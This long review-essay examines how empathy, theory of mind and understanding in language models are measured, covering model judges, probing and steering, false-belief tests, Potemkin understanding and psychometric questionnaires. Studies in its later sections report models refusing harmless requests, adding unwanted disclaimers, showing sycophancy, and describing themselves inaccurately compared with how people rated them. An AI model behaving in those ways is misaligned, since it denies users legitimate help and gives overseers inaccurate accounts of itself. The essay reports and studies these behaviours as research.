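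The benchmark also separates substance from warmth less well than its goal suggests. GPT-4o wrote the non-empathetic replies in a colder tone, so the pairs still differ in warmth, though less obviously. A scorer that was very good at detecting subtle warmth could do well without assessing understanding. Jisun's pairs test cognitive empathy better because the two replies in each pair are equally warm and differ only in how specific their understanding is. A specification for such a test should require many pairs like these, confirmation from several people that the pairs differ as intended, and the writer's own report of the feeling as the answer key.

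### When language models are reliable judges

Kumar and colleagues make a good case for using language models as judges of expressed empathy. They took 50 text conversations from each of four collections. In each conversation, one person described a problem and another offered support. Three communication researchers, all co-authors, rated the conversations on 21 qualities from four schemes, including EPITOME. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the same conversations, and Kumar and colleagues compared the researchers' and the model's ratings with those from crowd workers.

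Across the 21 qualities, the median weighted kappa was 0.58 between pairs of experts, 0.60 between Gemini and the experts' median rating, and 0.33 between the crowd workers and the experts' median rating. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave ratings similar to Gemini's. Gemini also tended to agree with the experts on the qualities where the experts agreed with one another, such as giving advice or asking questions. Crowd workers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 qualities. In the Lend an Ear experiment, a model's scores had also matched human preferences well.

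The comparison favours Gemini somewhat, because a median of three ratings contains less random error than one expert's rating. This may be why Gemini agreed with the experts on Interpretations at 0.59, while the experts agreed with one another at only 0.29. Gemini's instructions also contained three examples with expert scores, which could have taught it these experts' standards. The experts, by contrast, had little shared training, and Kumar and colleagues expect more training to improve their agreement.

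A good overall median can also hide an important failure. On whether a supporter dismissed the other person's emotions, the experts' median kappa was 0.49, but Gemini agreed with them at only 0.17. For a charity that wants to catch harmful replies, this result matters more than the overall median. The charity would need to test its judge on known examples of dismissive replies, including polite ones.

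Good average agreement can also hide errors that favour one group. Pita describes a study by Ashwin and colleagues in which four language models coded 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts. For ten of the 19 codes, the best model's errors were related to who was speaking. Those errors alone could create a difference between the groups that did not exist in the interviews. A smaller model trained on experts' codes had this problem with only one code. An empathy judge could similarly be stricter about replies to people who write in a particular dialect, so its errors need checking within each group of users.

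The judge's instructions are part of the instrument too. In research on moral language that Pita reviewed, GPT-4 found only about 15% of the comments that people had coded as concerning authority when it was asked about each moral theme separately. When it chose from a list of all the themes, it applied the authority label far too often. A specification therefore needs to include the judge's exact version and the full text of its instructions, and a new positive control must be run if either changes.

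Some researchers want to replace a judge's single overall score with a set of smaller checks. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) argue in *EMPA* that a single score doesn't separate the intensity of emotional language from its effectiveness, since an intensely sympathetic reply can make someone more resistant if it misses what they need. Their judge checks separate criteria and cites evidence from the conversation for each, and a fixed rule combines the results. Pita proposes a similar method that tests each component of the definition separately and requires a supporting passage from the text for each.

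Having the judge quote its evidence makes mistakes easier to find. If a judge gives credit for understanding and cites "I'm so sorry", a researcher can see the error at once. But a judge may reach its verdict for other reasons and then pick a suitable passage, so the quotation doesn't prove how it decided. The researcher should also delete or change the cited passage and check whether the score changes.

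### Whether human judgment should be the standard

Kumar and colleagues assess a model judge by comparing it with experts. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, argue that human judgment is too unstable to serve as the standard for emotional support. They point out that human raters often disagree, that ratings vary with the rater's background and culture, and that people tend to favour long and fluent replies. They put the maximum correlation between human raters' scores at about 0.45.

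An average can still be reliable when individual raters correlate weakly. If two raters typically correlate at 0.45 and their disagreements are random, the average of ten raters has a reliability of 0.89. If the disagreements are systematic, averaging doesn't remove them. Ten young Americans and ten older Japanese people might produce stable averages that differ from each other. In that case, the specification has to state whose judgment counts.

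The choice of standard matters because experts and recipients can rate the same reply differently. In Kumar and colleagues' data, crowd workers agreed with support seekers more closely than experts did on six of the nine qualities the seekers rated (median kappa 0.33 versus 0.11). Kumar and colleagues suspect this may be because seekers and crowd workers both tend to rate generously. Even so, recipients are the better standard for perceived empathy, and experts for expressed empathy.

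Huang and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that don't require human ratings. Judges from different model families should agree, other judges should reproduce the findings, and the scores should rank models in a known order of capability. In their study of 49 models, five judges individually reached correlations of 0.47 to 0.63, and their combined score reached about 0.84. Rerunning one judge changed the scores much less than switching to another judge did, so using several different judges is more informative than repeating one.

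The first two kinds of evidence are still forms of agreement. Judges from different companies learn from much of the same text and may prefer the same wording, just as people and ChatGPT shared a mistaken theory about speed dates. The third kind depends on more capable models also being more empathic, but the study's own results cast doubt on this. GPT-5 scored 2.44 points lower than GPT-4.1, on a scale from 1 to 10, for knowing when not to give advice.

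The same study also provides evidence that is closer to a positive control. When Huang and colleagues told GPT-5 to listen rather than try to solve the problem, its score for holding back advice rose by 3.46 points. They also tested the instrument on artificial cases with known behaviour, and 13 of 16 predictions about the scores were correct. These results are more persuasive than agreement because the researchers knew in advance which way the scores should move.

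Testing a judge on cases with known differences does not remove the need for human ratings. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence does not replace a study in which people use the same scoring instructions. On a collection of human support conversations, their judges' scores correlated with human ratings at about 0.40, and at less than half that after a correction for tied ratings. A sensible procedure would first use cases with known differences to check that a judge detects the behaviour, and then use human ratings to check that the people who receive the behaviour understand it as the researchers expect.

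### Reading a property from inside the model

Researchers can also look for signs of empathy in a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes as it processes text in a series of steps called layers. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict a property of the text, such as the writer's emotion, from one layer's activations. If the probe succeeds on texts it wasn't trained on, the activations contain information about that property.

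In *From Encoding to Generation*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026) trained probes on the activations of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from 2024, using 4,000 short descriptions of situations, each labelled with one of ten emotions. The best probe identified the emotion in 63.6% of new descriptions, compared with 10% for random guessing. But a classifier that used only word counts reached 54.6%. The probe's advantage over word counts was nine points, much smaller than its advantage over guessing.

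Even a perfectly accurate probe wouldn't show that the model uses the information the probe extracts. Activations retain many details of a text, and a probe can learn to extract one that has no effect on the reply.

Bollepally and colleagues looked for signs of use in the model's *attention*, the weights that determine how much each earlier piece of text contributes to the current computation. While the model wrote a reply, pieces of the user's message related to the emotion received 1.89 times as much attention as the other pieces. They acknowledge that attention doesn't establish cause, and that showing these pieces shaped the reply would require intervening in the model.

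They also compared the activations for each message and its reply with the pattern typical of the user's emotion. The reply matched less closely than the message in 77% of 200 cases, and the match fell most for anger and fury. This shouldn't count as a loss of empathy, because a good reply to a furious person is usually calm. A model that answered with fury would score better on this measure. Bollepally and colleagues define affective empathy as producing an appropriate response, which differs from sharing a feeling. Similarity to the user's emotion is a poor measure of either.

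### Changing the signal and watching the score

Besides using probes, Jisun altered the activations. For each component of empathy, Jisun took 100 exchanges with a strong EPITOME label and 100 with a label of zero, and subtracted one group's average activations from the other's. This gave a *direction*, a pattern of changes that distinguishes the groups. After Jisun removed what a summary of the surface text could predict, the directions still separated new exchanges by 0.67 to 1.10 standard deviations on average.

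In *steering*, a researcher adds a direction to the model's activations while it writes. If the model uses the affective direction to produce affective empathy, adding it should make the replies more affective. The classifier's affective score rose by 0.29 points in Qwen (26% of the difference in score between its replies to emotional and neutral prompts), 0.11 in Llama (8%) and 0.05 in Gemma (4%). In Qwen, the increase was larger than with any of 12 random directions of the same size, so it wasn't just a result of disturbing the model.

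Even the result for Qwen is hard to interpret. GPT-4o also gave higher affective ratings as the steering increased, but Moonshot did not. The classifier was trained on the same kind of labels that defined the steering direction, so both the classifier and the direction could reflect emotional vocabulary. The human panel might have settled whether the replies seemed more empathic, but it had failed its calibration.

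Adding the cognitive direction changed the replies a good deal without changing their cognitive scores. This was the flat result that Jisun refused to interpret, because the classifier hadn't been shown to detect differences so small. Part of the problem may be that the cognitive direction represents understanding poorly, since it came from crowd workers' labels for Interpretations, the part of EPITOME on which experts agreed least.

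Jisun also tried *ablation*, which removes a direction from the activations at every layer. In Llama and Qwen this had no large effect, though the samples were too small to rule out a moderate one. In Gemma, removing the cognitive direction lowered the cognitive rating given by GPT-4o by 0.40 points on the seven-point scale and reduced the classifier's score from 0.31 to 0.11.

The replies had also shrunk from about 100 words to 66. GPT-4o rated longer replies higher, and once Jisun adjusted for length, the drop in its ratings shrank to 0.13 points and was no longer significant. The drop in the classifier's scores stayed almost the same, at 0.19. The classifier receives only the first 64 word fragments of a text, which makes it less sensitive to length. The drop in its scores was about as large as the difference the classifier had detected between Gemma's replies to emotional and neutral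 prompts. This is reasonable evidence that something in Gemma along that direction contributes to the understanding its replies communicate. However, the evidence comes from one model out of three, and removing the direction may have made the replies vaguer in general.

Like activation patching, these interventions can test whether a state in the model affects its replies, which ratings alone can't do. But Jisun still had to score the altered replies, so the conclusions could be no more reliable than the scoring. Researchers can rely less on scorers by choosing an outcome with a known answer. For example, they could remove the cognitive direction and ask the model to name the feeling that a writer had reported. If accuracy fell on this question but not on questions about other facts in the same message, that would be evidence that the model uses the direction to work out feelings.

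## Applying the same requirements to understanding

When people say that a language model understands chemistry, a joke or a customer's complaint, they can mean anything from reliable answers to conscious insight, and each meaning needs its own test.

### Four definitions and their tests

A student learning about electric circuits may answer the textbook's questions correctly. She may also be able to apply what she has learned to new cases, such as predicting which bulbs will go dark in a circuit she has never seen. She may do this with an internal model, a mental picture of how current flows that she can adjust and reason from. And she may consciously comprehend how the circuit works, so that she has the experience of seeing why a bulb goes out.

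These usually occur together in students, so a teacher can test one and assume the others. Nobody has established that they occur together in language models, so a specification has to identify which one the test is meant to measure.

| Definition of understanding | Suitable test | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | A representative sample of questions with an answer key | Whether the system can handle other kinds of question |
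| Use of a concept in new cases | Unpublished cases, including some where an obvious cue points to the wrong answer | How the system reaches its answers |
| An internal model of the subject | Experiments that change the system's internal state and check whether its answers change as predicted | Whether the system is conscious of anything |
| Conscious comprehension | None that researchers agree on | |

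As with empathy, a probe alone can't test for an internal model, because it doesn't show that the system uses the information it finds.

### Turing's conversation and Block's machine

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) considered the question "Can machines think?" He thought defining the words by their common use would turn the question into an opinion poll, which he called absurd. He replaced the question with a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Typing keeps the machine's voice and appearance from affecting the verdict, so the test depends entirely on what the machine writes.

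Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could behave identically in every possible situation even though only one of them is intelligent.

Block's example is a machine that looks up stored replies. Suppose programmers have written down every sensible typed conversation that fits into an hour. When the judge types a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that message and sends the next line. When the judge answers, it finds one that begins with all three lines, and so on. The machine could pass an hour-long test only by searching a list, and the intelligence in its replies would be the programmers'. If Block is right, a definition of understanding may have to cover how a system produces its answers as well as what they are.

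One behaviourist reply is that nobody could build such a machine. If a judge had 1,000 sensible messages to choose from at each turn, ten turns would allow 10³⁰ different conversations. Block's argument was about what intelligence is, so the machine only had to be possible in principle. But the reply matters for real systems, because a language model is far too small to store an answer to every conversation, although it could have memorised the few hundred items in a published test.

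Another reply, from Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) in *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, is that researchers should define a capability by the problem it solves and keep the method out of the definition. This is reasonable for someone who knows in advance which problems the system will face.

A system's method does affect its answers to problems outside the test. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, compare a program that multiplies with one that looks up products in a table. Both give the same answers for every pair of numbers in the table, but only the first can handle a new pair. Since no test can include every case, even a strict behaviourist has a practical reason to ask how a system produces its answers.

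### The bag of popcorn

Tests of *theory of mind*, the ability to infer what other people believe, want or feel, show how these definitions matter in practice. Many are *false-belief tasks*, in which a character believes something the reader knows is false.

In one item, a bag contains popcorn but its label says "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before and can't see inside it, reads the label. The correct answer is that she believes the bag contains chocolate.

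In an altered version, the bag is transparent. Sam still reads the misleading label, but she can now see the popcorn, so the correct answer is popcorn. *The Theory of Mind Utility* (2026) describes another alteration, in which Sam can't see inside but someone she trusts tells her what the bag contains, so the answer is again popcorn. A test needs both the original and altered versions, because a system that always repeats the label will get only the original right, and one that always names the real contents will get only the alterations right.

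Kosinski (2024) gave 11 language models 40 false-belief tasks. Each task included a false-belief story, three closely matched stories in which the character's belief was true, and reversed versions of all four. A model had to solve all eight to get credit, which made it unlikely to succeed by guessing. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children. Kosinski concluded that either theory of mind had emerged in the models or the tasks didn't measure it in people.

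Ullman (2023) made small changes to two of Kosinski's stories, such as making the bag transparent. GPT-3.5 had passed the original versions but gave wrong answers to the changed ones. Ullman took this as evidence that the model had not grasped the principle behind the task.

Strachan and colleagues (2024) compared GPT and Llama 2 models with 1,907 people on theory-of-mind tests. GPT-4 performed at or above the human level on false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. People also made more mistakes on altered false-belief items, though fewer than the models did.

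Hu and colleagues explain much of the disagreement over these results by distinguishing whether a model gives the same answers as people from whether it reaches them by the same kind of computation. Most of the favourable evidence concerns answers, whereas critics use altered items to investigate the computation. A model could therefore match human answers on the standard items but reach them by a different kind of computation.

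A wrong answer about the transparent bag can also have causes unrelated to beliefs. A model may not connect "transparent" with being able to see the contents. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes research that traced many such errors to gaps in models' knowledge of the physical world. A tester can check for this by asking what is visible through the plastic before asking what Sam believes. The wording may also mislead, since a reader might assume the story mentions the label because Sam will rely on it.

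Correct answers can be equally misleading. If Anne leaves a fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom, a model may say that Anne will look in the kitchen only because forks are usually there. Developers may also train a model on published alterations, which could correct its answers to those items without improving its method. Hu and colleagues recommend using openly available models that don't change between tests, adding control questions for the other skills a task requires, and measuring human scores instead of assuming they are perfect.

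### How newer models do on altered items

In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new items based on Ullman's alterations, in case the models had seen the published ones. They tested several *reasoning models*, which developers train to work through intermediate steps before answering. They also tested Claude with this reasoning switched off. The table shows averages of the scores they report, which include partial credit.

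| Model | Ten altered items | Four altered items that depend on picturing the scene |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, with reasoning | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 90% | 0% |
| Grok-3-mini | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 85% | 25% |
| Claude, without reasoning | 70% | 0% |

In one of the four difficult items, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves for school. Someone then moves the flower to a suitcase in the same room. Claude called this a classic false-belief task and answered that Adu would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues marked the answer wrong. Unlike in the classic task, nothing hides the flower, so Adu could see where it is on returning.

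De Haan and colleagues suspect that models fail here because they can't visualise the room. But Claude may have recognised a familiar plot and given the usual answer. Asking what Adu would see from the doorway could help separate the two explanations. The scoring is also open to dispute, because Adu might walk to the chest before noticing the flower. Human answers to the same items would show how obvious the intended answer is.

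*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on beliefs about beliefs. A fourth-order question might be where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks a cake is. If all four watched the last person move the cake, and all know that the others watched, that one event settles all four layers, and the answer is where the cake went.

You and colleagues therefore counted how many different events a respondent needs to work out all the layers of a question. In Hi-ToM, an existing benchmark, only three of the 120 fourth-order questions required four different events. They then wrote new questions in which every layer depended on a different event, and tested GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on them without asking for step-by-step reasoning. Average accuracy fell from 73.5% on first-order questions to 20.0% on fourth-order ones. GPT-6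 Sol did best, but its accuracy fell from 92.0% to 32.5%.

People also found the questions hard, scoring 41.7% on fourth-order questions when a shortcut was available and 6.7% when it wasn't. They couldn't reread the stories, so their scores partly reflect memory and can't be compared fairly with the models' scores. The results show that earlier benchmarks overstated how well models handle nested beliefs, but not that the models lack an ability most people have.

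### Predicting someone and responding to them

In all these tests, the model answers questions about a character in a story. Riemer and colleagues distinguish *literal* theory of mind, which is predicting others correctly, from *functional* theory of mind, which is adapting one's own behaviour to them. Testers usually assume that people who can predict an opponent will use the prediction, but a language model may not.

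Older open models played 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. *Regret* measured the average number of points per round that a player lost by not playing perfectly. Choosing at random against this opponent gives a regret of 1.0. Llama 2 70B Chat, from 2023, predicted 92.1% of the opponent's moves, yet its regret was 0.857. If it had played the move that beats its own prediction each round, its regret would have been 0.119.

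Newer models don't necessarily have this problem. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 in a version of the same game against computer opponents of varying sophistication. GPT-5 adjusted how many steps ahead it reasoned to suit the opponent and outperformed the human participants.

They also used a game in which an employee chooses whether to work or shirk and an employer chooses whether to inspect. Asking GPT-4.1 to predict the employer's choice before making its own raised its average payoff from 18.5 to 27.8, not significantly different from the human average. This suggests that GPT-4.1 could make useful predictions but didn't normally use them. But the same instruction raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's payoff from 14.2 to 22.4, even though its predictions were worse than chance. A higher payoff therefore doesn't prove that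 a model understood its opponent, so testers should record predictions and actions separately.

### What the right answers depend on

A correct answer about what a character believes may depend more on keeping track of events than on reasoning about minds. Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, translate each story into a formal list of actions. A conventional program then worked out the state of the world after every action, and GPT-4o used this record to answer the question. Its accuracy rose from 61.4% to 88.3% on one benchmark and from 41.8% to 88.8% on another. People score 82.5% on the first and 93.5% on the second.

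Yi and colleagues conclude that such benchmarks mainly penalise models for misreading stories and losing track of events, not for poor reasoning about beliefs. This conclusion is too strong, because the program also records what each character has seen and heard. Knowing that Sam saw only the label is most of what someone needs to infer her belief. Yi and colleagues also examined 40 of the remaining errors and attributed 27 to reasoning about beliefs or hypothetical situations.

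In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) examined the internal workings of language models, mainly Qwen2.5 14B, a small model from 2024. They compared three tasks with the same structure. In the first, a character's belief is out of date because an object has moved. In the second, a photograph is out of date for the same reason. In the third, a copied list in computer code keeps its old values after the original changes.

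They used activation patching on every *attention head*, a component that passes information between parts of a text, to measure how much each shifted the model's answer. Largely the same heads detected that a belief, a photograph or a copied list no longer matched the current state of things. The patterns of effects correlated at 0.76 to 0.90 across the three tasks. Other heads, mostly in later layers, then retrieved the answer.

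Sahin and colleagues also altered these heads directly. A change calculated from the photograph task shifted answers about beliefs slightly more than one calculated from the belief task. Transfer was weaker in other cases. For example, a change calculated from code had only 23% as much effect on answers about photographs as one calculated from the photograph task.

Qwen2.5 therefore does something more general than recalling a story about Sam. But the mechanism isn't specific to minds, whereas one region of the human brain responds more to false beliefs than to false photographs. These experiments are good evidence that Qwen2.5 understands beliefs in simple stories if understanding a belief means keeping track of how it differs from reality. They aren't evidence of understanding if that requires a mechanism specifically for minds, although Sahin and colleagues leave open that the model has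 one as well.

### Potemkin understanding

A model can also explain an idea well and then fail to use it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) describes how GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in an ABAB poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that the word didn't rhyme. The paper names this combination after Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

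Mancoridis and colleagues begin by explaining why short exams work for people. Someone who wrongly believes that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake when defining a haiku and when writing one. People misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways, so an examiner can choose a few questions that expose them all. They call the smallest such set of questions a *keystone*.

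An *interpretation* f labels every possible definition or example of a concept as valid or invalid. Let f* be the correct interpretation, and F_h the set of interpretations that people can hold. A set of questions S is a keystone if, for every f in F_h,

f = f* on every question in S implies f = f* everywhere.

The guarantee covers only interpretations in F_h. A model's interpretation may come from a different set, F_l, and could match f* on the exam but differ from it elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that a test designed for people is valid for models only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do.

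"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. It used a correct definition as the keystone, the answer taken as evidence of understanding. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they failed 40% of the tasks that required producing an example and 40% of those that required editing one. They also misclassified about 28% of examples, which the paper reports as 0.55 on a scale where guessing scores 1.

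The formal argument supports a weaker conclusion than the one drawn from it. A human keystone works for models if F_l and F_h are the same, but it also works if they differ, as long as it catches every mistaken interpretation that a model might hold. For example, a model might believe that every haiku must mention a fish, which no person believes. This misunderstanding wouldn't invalidate a test that asks for a definition of a haiku, because the model's answer would reveal it.

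The premise about people also needs evidence. Many students can recite the definition of an equilibrium in game theory but can't find one. Mancoridis and colleagues judged from examples that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make the models' mistakes, but they didn't measure human performance on the same tasks. They tried a stricter keystone that also required several correct classifications, which only modestly improved the models' chances of getting ten further questions right. But ten out of ten is a demanding standard, since a model with 95% accuracy on independent questions would meet it only about 60% of the time.

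The argument also assumes that a model has one stable interpretation to test. To check this, Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept and later classify it. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is no better than chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and o3-mini, a reasoning model, scored 0.03. GPT-4o's answers often contradicted one another, so a single consistent misunderstanding can't explain all of its failures.

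These results still show that, for these models, defining a concept correctly was poor evidence of being able to use it. An instrument should therefore test that ability directly. For example, a model that defines envy correctly should also have to recognise it in messages that never use the word, distinguish it from admiration, and rewrite a message to remove the envy.

### Which parts of a theory a benchmark tests

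A benchmark's name can suggest that it covers a whole ability when its tasks cover only part of it. *Theory Trace Card* (Karimi-Malekabadi, Abdurahman and colleagues, 2026) proposes that researchers publish a short card with each evaluation of a social ability. The card states the theory behind the test, the components that the theory distinguishes, which of those components the test involves, how the task and scoring work, and what the results do and don't support.

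Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues' card for Kosinski's study divides theory of mind into a cognitive part, such as tracking beliefs, and an affective part, such as tracking emotions. They supplied these components themselves because Kosinski's paper didn't state them. The tasks test only belief tracking, so GPT-4's 75% is no evidence that it can tell how Sam will feel when she opens the bag, let alone that it will respond well to her disappointment.

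Their invented empathy test shows the same problem. A model reads a short description of a situation and picks an emotion from a list. In the theory they use, empathy has four components: sharing feelings, keeping oneself distinct from the other person, taking their perspective, and regulating one's own emotions. The test involves only perspective taking, so a perfect score would leave the other three unmeasured.

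Naming a component on a card doesn't show that the component produces the score. Someone could list "belief tracking" for the popcorn item, and a model could still pass by repeating the bag's label. Researchers therefore need to support the card with altered items and, where they have access to the model, with experiments like those on Qwen2.5.

Researchers can also fill in the same card differently, as Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues acknowledge. Their card for EmpatheticDialogues, a collection of conversations about emotional situations, lists both compassion and appraisal of the other person's situation as components the test involves. Yet the conclusion on the card is only that good performance supports a claim of cognitive empathy. Because the card lists the components separately from the conclusion, a reader can see the mismatch and ask why the conclusion leaves out compassion.

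## What a score predicts and which claims it permits

Most people who look up a chatbot's empathy score want to know how the chatbot will behave after the test. *Predictive validity* is how well a score predicts a later outcome, such as a job applicant's performance at work. *Ecological validity* is how well a result holds in the everyday setting where people will rely on it. A model's score on a questionnaire could predict its answers to next month's questionnaire almost perfectly without predicting how it would reply to a widow who contacts a bereavement charity. Researchers compare the score with an outcome called the *criterion*, and finding a good criterion can be harder than building the test.

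### Questionnaires compared with behaviour

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models three questionnaires designed for people, on sexism, racism and morality. They then gave the models everyday tasks in which each attitude might show. Most of the models were open-weight models from 2024 and 2025, such as Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3, and two were versions of Gemini 2.5.

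To test for sexism, the researchers had each model write reference letters for 24 women and 24 men of matching ages and occupations, then counted stereotyped words, such as "warm" for women and "leader" for men. To test for racism, they had each model recommend neighbourhoods in ten American cities to users who differed only in whether they called themselves white or black. The score was how much better off the neighbourhoods recommended to white users were than those recommended to black users. To test morality, they had each model give advice on 227 dilemmas, and GPT-4o judged whether the advice favoured a particular value, such as loyalty or respect for authority.

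The questionnaire scores correlated with one another much as they do in people (0.47 for sexism and racism, for example). But their correlations with behaviour were negative or weakly positive in the 16 models that could do the tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low on the sexism questionnaire and wrote the most stereotyped letters. Jung and colleagues suspect that blunt statements such as "Women are too easily offended" trigger safety training that an ordinary request for a letter doesn't.

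The behavioural scores have weaknesses too. The list of stereotypically female words includes "him" and "her" but not "his", so letters about women score higher partly because of English grammar. On the housing task, the smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, showed almost no racial gap (0.01), while the gap in the Qwen 2.5 family grew from 0.86 in the smallest version to 3.21 in the largest. A small model may treat users equally only because it hasn't learned which neighbourhoods are rich. With 16 models, a correlation has to be about 0.5 in size to be statistically significant. The study is good evidence that these questionnaires can't replace observing behaviour, but weaker evidence that scores and behaviour are inversely related.

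### A questionnaire written for language models

Questionnaires written for humans might fail because they ask about the wrong traits. Contreras tested this in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* by writing 300 items about habits that matter in chatbots, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers. Twenty-five models available in early 2026 answered every item 30 times. Their answers formed five groups, each with a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.93.

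Each of the 25 models also replied five times to each of 20 ordinary requests, which gave 2,500 samples of behaviour. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of the samples, and three language-model judges rated all 2,500. The table shows the correlations across models.

| Tendency | Self-report and human ratings | Human ratings and model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness: adapts to the user and engages | 0.18 | 0.59 |
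| Deference: stays within the request, withholds judgment | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness: is cautious, refuses ambiguous requests | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness: is original and opinionated | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity: adds preambles, disclaimers and offers | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| **Average** | 0.09 | 0.51 |

People and model judges largely agreed about how the models behaved, but the models' descriptions of themselves hardly matched people's ratings. Noise in the human ratings can't explain the mismatch, because the ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Verbosity was a partial exception, but its confidence interval included zero, and self-reported verbosity correlated at only 0.12 with the number of words a model wrote.

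Self-reported responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the model judges' ratings and at 0.18 with people's ratings. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.04) and was one of several comparisons. Still, a researcher who checked a self-report only against model judges would have thought it fairly accurate. Contreras acknowledges that 20 requests are a narrow sample of behaviour and that confirming a correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models.

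### When self-reports do predict behaviour

Broad traits predict specific actions poorly in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) therefore asked 11 models what they intended to do in a particular task, for example whether they would turn over cards carefully in a gambling game. They varied the temperature, the random seed and the system prompt, and checked whether a model's behaviour changed along with its stated intentions. Broad personality scores barely predicted behaviour, but when the questions about intentions and the task were in the same conversation, stated intentions had an average correlation of 0.40 with behaviour on three tasks, which measured risk-taking, honesty and *sycophancy*, or telling people what they want to hear.

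Much of this success depended on the model having its earlier answers in its context. When the questions and the task were in separate conversations, the correlation for sycophancy fell from 0.47 to −0.07. For honesty it fell only from 0.67 to 0.53, so some self-reports carry over to a new conversation. But across all tasks, only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive correlation.

These correlations describe changes within one model, while the other two studies compared different models, so the results don't conflict. None of the three studies tested empathy, so a researcher who wants to use an empathy questionnaire in place of observation would need to run the same kind of check, using specific questions ("Do you ask what happened before you give advice?") and collecting the replies in separate conversations.

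### High ratings and human preferences

Researchers who observe behaviour must still choose a criterion. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, compared two plausible ones, which source people chose and how highly they rated its replies. In three of the four studies, participants imagined a series of situations, such as arriving to visit their father and finding him dead. Each time, they chose a card deck labelled "HUMAN" or "AI", received a reply that really came from that source, and rated it on a seven-point scale. In the remaining study, participants described six situations of their own and later received replies to up to two of them. ChatGPT-4o wrote the AI replies.

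| Situations | Participants | Choices of a human | Rating advantage of AI replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined | 152 | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| Imagined | 196 | 57.8% | 0.83 |
| Imagined, with human replies selected for quality | 195 | 62.1% | 0.18 |
| Participants' own | 148 | 58.4% | 0.26 |

The two results are compatible, although Wenger and colleagues call them a paradox. Participants chose a source before seeing the reply, then rated the text. Someone can prefer a letter from a friend and still think a stranger's letter is better written. Participants rated AI replies higher even with accurate labels, which had lowered AI's ratings in the experiments by Rubin and colleagues. However, they rated only replies from the source they had chosen for each situation, and they may have chosen AI for the situations they thought suited it.

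The choices are also a limited criterion. The preference for humans was modest, at 57% to 62%, and about a quarter of the participants in the first and last studies chose AI most of the time. Choosing a human had no downside for participants, whereas someone who contacts a charity at night might have to wait until morning. In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), Wenger suggests that AI empathy may be most valuable when no human is available, and a forced choice between AI and a human can't measure its value in that situation.

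Choices predict whether people will use a service better than recipients' ratings do, as long as the study includes realistic waiting times. Ratings are better for deciding which of two automated replies to send when people will receive one either way. Neither measure establishes that the service helps people.

### Assisting with care and providing it

Schaich Borg and Read (2024) argue in *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* that developers should decide what a system is for before working out which parts of empathy that purpose requires. They compare three medical uses.

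A system that answers patients' questions should reply in a way that helps them take in the information, follow good advice and feel able to ask again. It can do this with a rough idea of the patient's feelings. A sensible criterion would be whether patients follow the advice and come back.

An AI care assistant helps an elderly or disabled person with daily life, for example by reminding them to take their medicine. It needs an accurate idea of what that person feels and believes, and sometimes of what they can see, but it doesn't need feelings of its own. If it guides a confused man home, it has to work out whether he has noticed the traffic light. A test built from written messages would not measure this ability, however many messages it contained.

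A care provider, such as an AI therapist, is meant to make patients feel truly cared for, because patients who feel this way tend to have better health outcomes. Some researchers argue that this requires the provider to have real feelings that respond to the patient's joy and suffering. Schaich Borg and Read adopt that requirement for the sake of argument, but acknowledge that future research may find it unnecessary for some patients.

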